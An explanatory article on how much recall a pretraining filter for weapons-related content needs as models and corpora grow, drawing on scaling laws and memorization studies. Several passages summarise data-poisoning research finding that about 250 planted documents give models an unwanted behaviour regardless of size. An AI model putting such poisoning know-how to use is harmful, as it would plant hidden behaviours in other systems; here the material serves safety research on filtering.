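# Model size and the recall a pretraining filter needs to exclude rare hazardous content

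## Pretraining filters, missed documents and sample efficiency

A pretraining filter is a classifier or a set of rules that removes selected documents from a language model's training text before training begins. Developers mostly use such filters to remove technical knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33 percent, while the models kept their useful capabilities.

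Filtering is appealing because it acts before a model learns hazardous content. Later safety training tends to hide such knowledge without erasing it, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo these safeguards. But every filter misses some hazardous documents, so a developer who relies on one has to decide how much it may miss. Researchers disagree on whether a limit that is safe for a small model is also safe for a large one.

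### Pretraining, tokens and loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

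Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average this over many tokens. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 1/2, 2.30 when *p* is 1/10, and zero when *p* is 1. A model's loss on one kind of text, such as medical articles, is a rough measure of how much it has learned about that subject.

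Even in academic work, pretraining datasets contain too many documents for people to read. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of which came from about 410 million documents. Software has to sort them, and it must use little compute per document.

### How a filter sorts documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons out of the pretraining data. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had chosen as examples of the subject, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks. About 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents had two or more, and the strict version of the filter removed all of them.

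In the milder version, documents that the blocklist caught went on to a classifier, a small neural network that the researchers had trained on labeled examples. The classifier gave each stretch of a document a score between 0 and 1, estimating how likely that stretch was to belong to the unwanted subject. The filter removed the document if any stretch scored above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so a document had to look almost certainly harmless to stay.

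The threshold is set so low because the scores of hazardous and harmless documents overlap. A paper on vaccines, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on making a virus more transmissible. With a threshold of 0.5, a hazardous document that scores 0.3 gets through. A threshold of 0.01 catches it, along with every harmless document that scores between 0.01 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold never catches fewer hazardous documents, but harmless ones make up a growing share of the additional documents removed. At a threshold of zero, the filter would remove nearly the entire corpus. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) varied the threshold of a classifier that scores single tokens to remove between 3 and 50 percent of the corpus. As the classifier removed more, the models became worse at predicting medical text, as intended, but also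 at predicting other text.

The table illustrates four terms that describe how well a filter does, using counts for an imaginary corpus of one million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The filter removes 8.42 percent of all documents and 98.2 percent of the hazardous ones. Both rates are those of the strict blocklist used by O'Brien and colleagues, the first from their pretraining corpus and the second from their test set.

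| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 982 | 18 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 83,218 | 915,782 | 999,000 |
| Total | 84,200 | 915,800 | 1,000,000 |

*Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, here 982 of 1,000, or 98.2 percent. The *miss rate* is one minus recall, here 1.8 percent. The 18 hazardous documents that the filter fails to remove are the *missed documents*, and the model trains on them. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, here 982 of 84,200, or 1.2 percent. *Prevalence* is the share of documents in the unfiltered corpus that are hazardous, here 0.1 percent.

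O'Brien and colleagues reported a precision of 44 percent for the same blocklist, far above 1.2 percent. The difference comes mostly from the test set, where more than a third of the documents were on the unwanted subject. When hazardous documents are rare, the same rule flags far more harmless documents for each hazardous one it finds, so a precision figure means little unless the prevalence of hazardous documents is also known. Recall does not depend on prevalence, provided that the hazardous documents in the test set resemble those in the corpus.

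A filter with high recall can still miss many hazardous documents. If one document in a thousand were hazardous in a corpus of 410 million, a filter with 98.2 percent recall would let through more than 7,000 hazardous documents.

### Sample efficiency

Whether 7,000 documents are many or few depends on a model's *sample efficiency*, which is how much it learns from each training example. In the classic study of this, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They found that larger models reached a given loss after fewer tokens. The smallest possible model needed almost 100 times as much data as a very large one.

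The formula that they fitted to their training runs makes the reason visible:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.076 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here N is the number of parameters, S is the number of training updates, and N_c (about 8.8 × 10¹³) and S_c (about 2,100) are constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as training continues. A larger model has a smaller first term, so it can reach the same loss with a larger second term, and therefore after fewer updates. With these constants, a model with one billion parameters reaches a loss of 3.0 in about a fifth of the updates that a model with 100 million needs. It also needs about a fifth of the data, because in these fits the most efficient amount of text per update depends only on the loss.

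Later work still presents the result in this form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a standard observation that a larger model has a lower loss for the same number of tokens and needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

Kaplan and colleagues, however, measured average loss on web text. A filter for hazardous content targets rare facts, and average loss does not show how many times a model of a given size must be trained on a rare fact before it can reproduce it. It seems plausible that a model that learns faster on average also learns rare facts faster, but this needs separate evidence.

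### Why larger models also train on more text

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. That advice, under which corpora would have grown slowly, did not last. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the training text should double each time the model size doubles. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of one fixed training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be.

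They tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computing power as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad exam of academic subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

The rule follows from the shape of the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote it as

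L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, and the other letters are constants to fit. Computing power C is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can have more of one only by giving up some of the other. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives a best ratio D/N that grows as C raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). In practice α and β come out nearly equal. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the exponent is then close to zero and the best ratio hardly changes with the budget. It sits at about 20 tokens per parameter, and training at that ratio is *compute-optimal training*.

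Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with one billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, one with ten billion on 205.1 billion, and one with a trillion on 21.2 trillion, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. A small model is cheaper to run, which is a reason to train it for longer than this, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on about 80 tokens per parameter. Corpus size is therefore a separate choice from model size, although the two have tended to rise together.

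### The case for raising recall as models grow

Together, these points support the claim that a filter good enough for today's model will not be good enough for a larger one. Below, an *exposure* means one occasion when a model trains on a given document, fact or example.

1. Every filter misses some hazardous documents, and the model trains on them.
2. Larger models need fewer exposures to learn something.
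3. Larger models train on larger corpora, which contain more hazardous documents.
4. At a fixed recall, a larger model therefore trains on more missed documents and needs fewer of them to acquire the unwanted knowledge. To prevent this, recall has to rise with model size.

Few dispute the first premise. The second extends the finding on average loss to rare content, which leaves the gap already described. The third is mostly arithmetic. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, recall is 98.2 percent, and documents are as long on average as those O'Brien and colleagues used, a compute-optimal model of one billion parameters would train on about 300 missed documents, and one of ten billion on about 3,000. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that larger web corpora would contain more toxic and private text in total, if not as a share of the text. The calculation assumes that prevalence stays constant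 as the corpus grows. If a developer found the extra text in sources with little hazardous material, such as novels, the number of missed documents would grow more slowly than the corpus.

The conclusion does not require both the second and third premises. Even if models of every size needed the same number of exposures, a growing corpus would be enough to raise the required recall.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Data Filtering* that "larger models demand increasingly accurate classifiers" to maintain the same level of protection. They base this on data poisoning research, in which experimenters plant documents in the training text to give a model an unwanted behavior. A near-constant number of documents (about 250 in the best-known experiment) has been enough for models of very different sizes. As the corpus grows, a constant number of documents becomes a smaller share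 of it, so a filter would have to let through a smaller share.

The inference is reasonable but indirect. An experimenter writes a poisoned document to produce one specific behavior, while a missed document is ordinary text that happens to contain something hazardous, so the two may affect a model differently. Shilov and colleagues tested imperfect filters on a 64-million-parameter model that they tried to keep from learning Spanish, and the protection weakened quickly once even a little Spanish got through. This shows that misses can matter a lot at that size. Their comparison across sizes tested a different safeguard, so it gives no direct evidence on whether larger models need filters with higher recall.

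In experiments so far, filtering has become more effective as models grew, which counts against the argument. This evidence extends only to 1.8 billion parameters, the size of the largest model that Rathi and Radford trained. They warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn from the few samples the filter misses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also say it is unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering.

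A recall target has to be specific to a model and a corpus. It depends on three quantities: the number of hazardous documents in the unfiltered corpus, the share of those documents that the filter misses, and the *tolerable number*, or *k*, which is the largest number of exposures to missed documents at which the model still fails to acquire the unwanted knowledge or behavior.

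## Working out the recall a filter needs

Suppose a corpus contains H hazardous documents and a filter removes a share R of them. The filter then misses (1 − R)H documents. If the model trains on each of those e times, it gets e(1 − R)H exposures to hazardous text, and the developer wants that number to be no larger than the tolerable number, k. Rearranging gives the recall the filter needs:

R ≥ 1 − k/(eH)

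The fraction k/(eH) is the highest miss rate the developer can accept. With 10,000 hazardous documents, one pass over the data and a k of 100, the filter may miss 1 percent of them, so it needs 99 percent recall. If eH is smaller than k, the formula gives a recall below zero, which means the model would not learn the unwanted content even from unfiltered text.

The developer chooses e, has to estimate H, and can only infer k from experiments. H is the prevalence times the number of documents in the corpus, so at constant prevalence it doubles when the corpus doubles.

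### Counting exposures

In the simplest case, the model passes over the data once and e is 1. Filtering raises e slightly. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass to make up for the text the filter had removed, so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model.

Uneven repetition matters more. Developers draw on some sources more often than others, especially late in training. O'Brien and colleagues switched to a mix that was 30 percent academic text for their last 50 billion tokens. A developer who repeats one source ten times has to count its hazardous documents ten times. If that source holds a tenth of the hazardous documents and the model sees the rest once, that source supplies more than half of the exposures. It would make sense to filter it more strictly than the others.

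Near-duplicates add exposures that a count of distinct documents leaves out. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token passages and altered copies of them in the training data of four small language models. They measured how easily a test could identify the passages a model had trained on. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

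Such copies are common. In SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies with about a tenth of the text changed. At 0.6 exposures each, the altered copies add 1,800, so the passage counts for 2,800 exposures instead of 1,000.

These figures are about wording. In the same experiments, a paraphrase counted mostly through the words it shared with the original and hardly at all through its meaning. But meaning is what matters for hazardous knowledge, and larger models may respond to it differently from small ones. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the changes that a document and its translation would each make to a model's parameters. In weaker models, the directions of the two changes were often no more alike than those for two unrelated documents,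 but they were clearly more alike in more capable models. A large model may therefore get from the German version of a protocol some of what it would get from a second copy of the English one.

Near-duplicates also make a filter's misses less predictable. Two nearly identical documents get nearly identical scores, so a filter tends to catch both or miss both. To be 95 percent sure of staying under a limit of 250 exposures, a developer would have to aim for an average of about 225 if misses were independent. If hazardous documents came in groups of ten that the filter always caught or missed together, the target would fall to about 180.

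The formula also pools all hazardous documents, as though each one brought the model closer to learning the same thing. That may be right for broad familiarity with a subject, but it is too strict for separate facts, because each fact then has its own count and the required recall depends on the most repeated one. In the example above, the filter needed 99 percent recall for 10,000 documents. If those documents were split equally among 100 unrelated procedures, the model would see each procedure 100 times without a filter, which is within the limit, so the developer would not need one. The rest of this section uses the pooled formula, which is the more cautious version.

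### How the target changes with scale

The recall target rises with model size only if k/(eH) falls, and whether it does depends on what drives learning. The table shows how the permitted miss rate changes under five assumptions when the model, the corpus or both become ten times larger. Each entry is the new permitted miss rate as a fraction of the old one, assuming constant prevalence and one pass over the data.

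| Assumption | Model and corpus 10 times larger | Only the corpus 10 times larger | Only the model 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant count: k is the same at every size | 1/10 | 1/10 | no change |
| Falling count: k drops to a fifth | 1/50 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| Constant share: a fixed hazardous share of the text is tolerable | no change | no change | no change |
| Falling share: the tolerable share shrinks as the model grows | 1/14 | no change | 1/14 |
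| Exhausted web: H cannot grow, k drops to a fifth | not possible | not possible | 1/5 |

If the count is constant, the permitted miss rate falls in inverse proportion to the size of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a near-constant count for poisoned documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some auditors of training data already assume that counts matter more than shares. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which describes a search for harmful terms in the training data of the language model Apertus, gives raw counts because earlier research suggests that learning depends on how often something occurs.

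If larger models also need fewer exposures, the permitted miss rate falls faster than the corpus grows. The table's figure of a fifth comes from Kaplan and colleagues' fits to average loss and may not hold for rare content.

The third assumption is that other text dilutes the hazardous text, so a model learns the hazardous content only if it makes up a large enough share of the training data. The tolerable number and H then both grow in proportion to the corpus, so a large model needs the same filter recall as a small one. Research on poisoning used to take this assumption for granted. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier experiments let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent.

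The tolerable share may depend on model size. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a critical share below which models learned almost nothing. It scaled roughly as model size to the power −1.152, so it was about 14 times smaller for a model ten times larger. Under compute-optimal training, the corpus also becomes ten times larger, so the number of documents in the critical share falls only by a factor of 1.4, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

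A constant count and a falling share imply different recall requirements when a developer trains the same model on more text. The extra text brings more hazardous documents, so the filter needs higher recall under a constant count, but not under a falling share, because the extra text also dilutes those documents. The difference matters in practice because many developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

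In the last row of the table, developers have used all the text on the web, so H stops growing. If e stays fixed, only a falling k can then raise the target. But developers who run out of new text can train on the old text again, which raises e. Exposures depend on e multiplied by H, so making two passes over a fixed corpus instead of one halves the permitted miss rate, just as doubling the corpus would, if the model learns as much from the second pass as from the first.

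H may also keep growing for a while after the web stops supplying new pages, because developers currently discard much of the web as low quality. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the best 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of a web corpus, ranked by an automatic score. Keeping only the top 3 percent worked best on small computing budgets, but lighter filtering overtook it as budgets grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that with enough compute, using no quality filter may work best. Neither result justifies dropping the hazard filter, which has to screen the extra text that a looser quality filter admits.

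### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that documents average 1,000 tokens, one in 100,000 is hazardous, and the model trains on the data once. The main value of k is 250, the number of poisoned documents that were enough to give models an unwanted behavior in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

That value is slightly generous, because k is the largest number of documents that still fails. In those experiments 250 documents succeeded and 100 did not, so k is between 100 and 249. The table therefore includes 100, and also 50 in case larger models need fewer.

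| Corpus (tokens) | Hazardous documents | Recall needed, k = 250 | k = 100 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion | 2,600 | 90.4% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| 1.4 trillion | 14,000 | 98.2% | 99.29% | 99.64% |
| 15 trillion | 150,000 | 99.83% | 99.93% | 99.97% |

The smallest corpus is the size of the one Souly and colleagues used for their 13-billion-parameter model, and the middle one is the size of Chinchilla's. Recent corpora can be larger than any of these. Kazdan and colleagues put the training data at about 1 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model and up to 40 trillion for the Llama 4 models. The filter would need 99.94 percent recall at 40 trillion tokens with k at 250.

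The permitted miss rate shows more clearly than recall how much harder the task becomes. As the required recall rises from 90.4 percent for the smallest corpus to 99.83 percent for the largest, the permitted miss rate falls from 9.6 percent, or about one hazardous document in ten, to 0.17 percent, or one in 600.

The recall needed for the largest corpus depends heavily on which assumption holds. If the tolerable share of hazardous documents is constant, 90.4 percent recall is still enough, and the model can safely train on the roughly 14,400 documents the filter misses. If the tolerable share falls at the rate Gu and colleagues measured, the filter needs 99.91 percent recall for a compute-optimal model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would have about 750 billion parameters. That is close to the 99.83 percent needed if the tolerable number of documents is constant.

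Prevalence can change the required recall more than any of these factors. With 15 trillion tokens and k at 250, a prevalence of one in a million requires 98.3 percent recall, one in 10,000 requires 99.983 percent, and one in 100 requires 99.9998 percent.

A tenfold error in k, e, the size of the corpus or the prevalence changes the permitted miss rate tenfold, but a developer knows some of these inputs more accurately than others. The developer has records of the corpus size and the number of passes. For poisoned documents, the experiments narrow k to a factor of two and a half, although it may be very different for ordinary text. The prevalence estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, depending on what the developer counts as hazardous.

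### How common hazardous text is

Most published estimates are for offensive or illegal content. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label a million web pages from each of three corpora. The model labeled 4.1 percent of pages as toxic in Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of the web. It labeled 2.1 percent as toxic in C4 and 3.9 percent in FineWeb, both of which other researchers had built by filtering Common Crawl. Pages that promoted or gave instructions for illegal activities, mostly smuggling and hacking, made up 0.7 to 0.9 percent of each corpus.

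These numbers are rough, partly because the language model found only 79 percent of the toxic pages in a set of 491 that experts had labeled by hand. How each category is defined affects the numbers even more. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found hate speech on 2 to 6 percent of Common Crawl pages and sexually explicit text on about 2 percent. Mendu and colleagues found a similar share of sexual content, 2.2 percent, but only 0.2 percent for hate and violence. They put pages that only report or discuss hatred in a separate category, which probably explains part of the gap.

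For technical knowledge, data published by O'Brien and colleagues allow an estimate of how much of the corpus was on the unwanted subject. They had a language model label about 75,000 of the documents that their blocklist had flagged, and it placed about 11 percent of them in the unwanted part of biology. If that sample was typical of the 8.42 percent of the corpus that the blocklist flagged, about 0.96 percent of the corpus was on the unwanted subject. The blocklist and their classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, together removed almost the same share, 0.94 percent of documents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier was trained partly on the language model's labels.

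One document in a hundred is a thousand times the prevalence in the worked example. But the stand-in subject is broad and includes a lot of ordinary virology. Text that would really help someone build a weapon must be much rarer, and none of these estimates gives a figure for it.

A developer therefore has to use the same definition of "hazardous" for H and for k. With a broad definition, H is in the millions, but most of those documents teach little that is dangerous, so k is probably large too. A narrow definition makes both H and k small. Combining a broad H with a k from experiments on concentrated, purpose-made documents gives a recall target that is far too strict.

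Prevalence also depends on how the developer selects the corpus. Mendu and colleagues found that pages discussing sensitive subjects without promoting harm made up 3.4 percent of Common Crawl but 10.6 percent of FineWeb. They attribute the difference partly to quality filters, which remove shopping sites but keep pages on news, health and law. Filtering may concentrate technical material in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues applied the same blocklist and classifier to their web corpus and to the science-heavy mix they used late in training. This removed 2.02 percent of documents from the science-heavy mix, about twice the share removed from the web corpus. A measurement on raw web pages could therefore understate prevalence in the corpus a model trains on.

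### Why k is not a sharp limit

The formula assumes that a model has learned nothing that matters after k exposures but has after k + 1. This may be roughly true for a single fact. Gu and colleagues found sharp transitions with made-up biographies that all had the same format. They expect the transitions to be less sharp in real text, where some pieces of knowledge are harder to learn than others and each has its own threshold. A model would then seem to learn a subject made up of thousands of such pieces gradually. The Spanish experiment by Shilov and colleagues is consistent with this, since even a few misses weakened the protection.

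If learning is gradual, k depends on how much learning the developer will accept. Suppose a model has acquired a share 1 − exp(−x/τ) of the unwanted knowledge after x exposures, where τ is a constant that sets how fast it learns. A developer who accepts 10 percent has a k of 0.11τ, and one who accepts 50 percent has a k of 0.69τ. The second can tolerate more than six times as many exposures with the same model and data.

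Exposures also differ in how much they affect a model. Timing can matter, since Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned documents to succeed when they packed many of them into the same training update. Content surely matters more, yet a complete protocol and a news story that mentions it in passing each count as one hazardous document.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained show how large this effect could be. If about 1 percent of their 410 million web documents, or about 4 million, were on the unwanted subject, a filter with 98.2 percent recall would have missed about 70,000 of them. With k at 250, the formula would have required 99.994 percent recall. Yet the model trained with the strict filter scored 24 percent, no better than guessing, on a version of the biology test that did not show it the answer choices side by side. The unfiltered model scored 36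 percent. On a multiple-choice version, the filtered model scored above chance, at 35 percent against 43 percent for the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that test-taking tricks account for some of the success on such questions.

So this model learned little of the knowledge the test covers from far more than 250 missed documents. A broad subject may take many more exposures to learn than a planted behavior. The missed documents may also have contained little hazardous knowledge, since each had fewer than two of the blocklist's terms. If a model learns a tenth as much from a missed document as it would from a removed one, a filter that catches 98.2 percent of hazardous documents keeps out about 99.8 percent of the hazardous knowledge.

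## How many exposures a fact takes at each model size

The tolerable number k is easiest to measure for a single fact or passage, because an experimenter can plant it in the training data a known number of times. Such experiments can also test whether larger models need fewer exposures to rare content, a question that can't be settled from results on average loss.

### Early measurements

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on the same text many times. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it as the most likely next token. They defined T(N, τ) as the fewest exposures to each training example that a model with N parameters needs to memorize a fraction τ of the data.

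On a corpus of about 103 million tokens, T(N, 0.9) fell steadily as N grew. At τ = 0.4 it hardly changed with size, because every model reached that level within the first few passes. A model can probably reach 40 percent without storing anything specific to the corpus, since much of any text can be guessed from grammar and common phrases. Reaching 90 percent requires details found only in this text, and larger models got there in fewer passes. The result held when every model had the same learning rate.

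But these models were trained only on the text they were memorizing. A document the filter misses is a tiny part of a very large corpus, and T(N, τ) doesn't measure how many exposures a model needs to memorize a document in that setting.

### Passages in a large corpus

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 83 billion tokens. About 98 percent of this was educational web text, and the rest was excerpts from out-of-copyright books. The excerpts included groups of 500, and each group's excerpts appeared a set number of times, between 1 and 128. Each of these excerpts was 8,192 tokens long.

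After training, the researchers gave each model the opening of an excerpt and compared its continuation with the real one. They scored the match from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of tokens that the two texts share in the same order. Unrelated passages score about 0.18.

Substantial verbatim recall took about 64 exposures at 1 billion parameters, 32 at 3 billion and 16 at 8 billion. The count halves each time the model gets roughly three times larger, so it is roughly proportional to N^(−2/3), where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would need about 22% as many exposures, close to the 20% that Kaplan and colleagues' fits give for average loss.

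Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a model with 70 billion parameters might memorize a sequence after two or three exposures. Each step up in size halves the number of exposures, which is 16 at 8 billion parameters. Two steps bring it to 4, and 70 billion is slightly more than two steps up, so the pattern suggests three or four exposures, a little more than their estimate.

The starting points are also rough because the number of repetitions doubled from one group to the next, so each model's true threshold could be as low as half the reported one. Depending on the true thresholds for the smallest and largest models, the count at 70 billion parameters could be anything from one to eight.

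### Evidence from larger models

A clean test would be to plant passages at known frequencies in the training data of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model. The *Apertus* technical report (2025) describes an experiment close to this, in which the developers planted book excerpts up to 128 times in the training data of language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On average, neither model's continuations matched the originals better than unrelated text would.

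However, the Apertus developers trained both models with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training objective to prevent verbatim recall. Xu and colleagues had found that Goldfish loss alone kept an 8-billion-parameter model's scores below 0.4 after 128 exposures, while most excerpts scored above 0.95 without it. The Apertus corpus was also about 180 times larger than the one Xu and colleagues used. The Apertus result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the extrapolation.

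Of 10,672 planted excerpts, 22 scored 0.7 or higher. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that also appeared many times in the web part of the corpus. Small differences in formatting changed which tokens the method left out, so the model could learn from one copy of a passage the tokens left out of another.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, and the researchers extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel by prompting it with the opening words. Since they did not know how often each book appeared in the training data, their results are compatible with a memorization threshold of 3 exposures or of 300.

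Reports that a model memorized a sequence after a single exposure may be mistaken. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce even though they seemed to occur only once or twice in its training data. Versions of the model saved before it reached those sequences could already produce them or something very similar. Either the training data contained uncounted copies, or the model could work out the text from general patterns.

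Random data rules out the second explanation. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some of which appeared far more often than others. Larger models still needed fewer exposures to memorize a sequence. When the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training, the models learned the new set much faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single exposure.

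Nguyen and colleagues explain this as learning to memorize, in which part of the network learns a general way of telling sequences apart and other parts can then store each new sequence with less training. Models of all sizes became more efficient at memorizing at a similar rate, but larger ones kept improving for longer. If the same happens with ordinary text, the number of exposures a fact needs depends on how much training a model has already had as well as on its size.

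The finding that larger models memorize text from fewer copies is well supported. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted texts up to 256 times and found that a model with 8 billion parameters memorized them from fewer copies than one with 1 billion. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports the same trend between 1 and 3 billion parameters. It is much less certain how far the number of copies needed falls beyond 8 billion.

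### Verbatim recall and usable knowledge

A threshold for verbatim recall can overestimate k, because someone who wants hazardous instructions does not need the original wording, or underestimate it, because they usually cannot prompt the model with the paragraph that came before the instructions.

An exposure count based on verbatim recall can be too high because a model learns a lot about a passage before it can recite it. After eight exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained scored 0.191 on recall, barely above the level for unrelated text. Yet it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 29 percent, compared with 6 percent for passages it had seen once. Wei and colleagues found that four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss of one of their 8-billion-parameter models, while exact recall showed a difference only at 16 copies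 or more.

The position of the repeated text within an excerpt also matters. Xu and colleagues trained models on excerpts in which 4,000 tokens of changing text came before the repeated part. Even after 128 exposures, neither the 1-billion nor the 8-billion-parameter model could recite the repeated part. The larger model had still learned to predict it, giving the correct token a typical probability of 27 percent, up from about 1 percent after one exposure. A developer who tested only for recitation would have missed this learning.

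The threshold can be too low because reciting a text is often easier than answering a question about it. Wei and colleagues planted made-up biographies. With 16 copies, an 8-billion-parameter model could almost always fill in a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

Studies of factual knowledge report higher exposure counts than studies of recitation. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer for each of 1,197 facts. A cutoff of 108 documents best predicted which facts a 7-billion-parameter model could recall in English, and it correctly classified 82 percent of the facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained 360-million-parameter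 models on invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and leveled off at around 1,000.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked inside models for a simple rule that connects, for example, every country to its capital. Models tend to recall such facts accurately when they have a rule of this kind. The rules appeared consistently once the subject and answer had occurred together in the pretraining data an average of 1,000 to 4,000 times, depending on the model.

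| What counts as learned | Parameters | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial verbatim recall (Xu and colleagues) | 1, 3 and 8 billion | 64, 32 and 16 |
| Answering a factual question in English (Liu and colleagues) | 7 billion | 108 documents |
| Top accuracy on invented facts (*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*) | 360 million | about 1,000 |
| A simple internal rule for a type of fact (Merullo and colleagues) | 1, 6 and 7 billion | 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 |

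The second and fourth rows probably overstate the number of exposures, because a document can mention France and Paris without saying that one is the capital of the other. The figure for the invented facts does not have this problem, but it is the number of exposures at which learning stopped, and the models had learned much of the material well before that.

Usable recall also improves with size, though perhaps more slowly than recitation. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the papers existed. Larger models correctly named less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Across ten models, the median citation count was proportional to model size to the power −0.35.

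If citations are a fair proxy for exposures, a model ten times larger needs about 0.45 times as many exposures, compared with 0.22 times under the pattern for verbatim recall. The proxy is loose because nobody outside the companies that trained the models can count how often each paper appeared in the training data. The median also describes only the papers that the models named themselves, not the rarest ones they can recall.

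There may be no sharp threshold for how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts they had seen ten times or fewer and forgot others they had seen more than 1,000 times. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore uses a curve to measure how efficiently models learn facts, with accuracy rising as exposures increase.

### Forgetting, spacing and paraphrase

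Exposures that come close together have a large effect, but much of it fades. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained existing models with up to 13 billion parameters on a few hundred new sentences. After three passes, most models could complete the sentences almost perfectly. When Orhan then trained one of the models on other text, its recall dropped steeply within ten updates, although it could still complete some of the sentences after 100,000.

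In pretraining, a fact takes more exposures because other text separates them. Wei and colleagues planted the same number of copies of the same texts in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and 8-billion-parameter models memorized less of the planted text when trained on the larger corpus. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the planted texts only in the first quarter of training showed no memorization of them at the end. A model of the same size trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than if they had been spread evenly.

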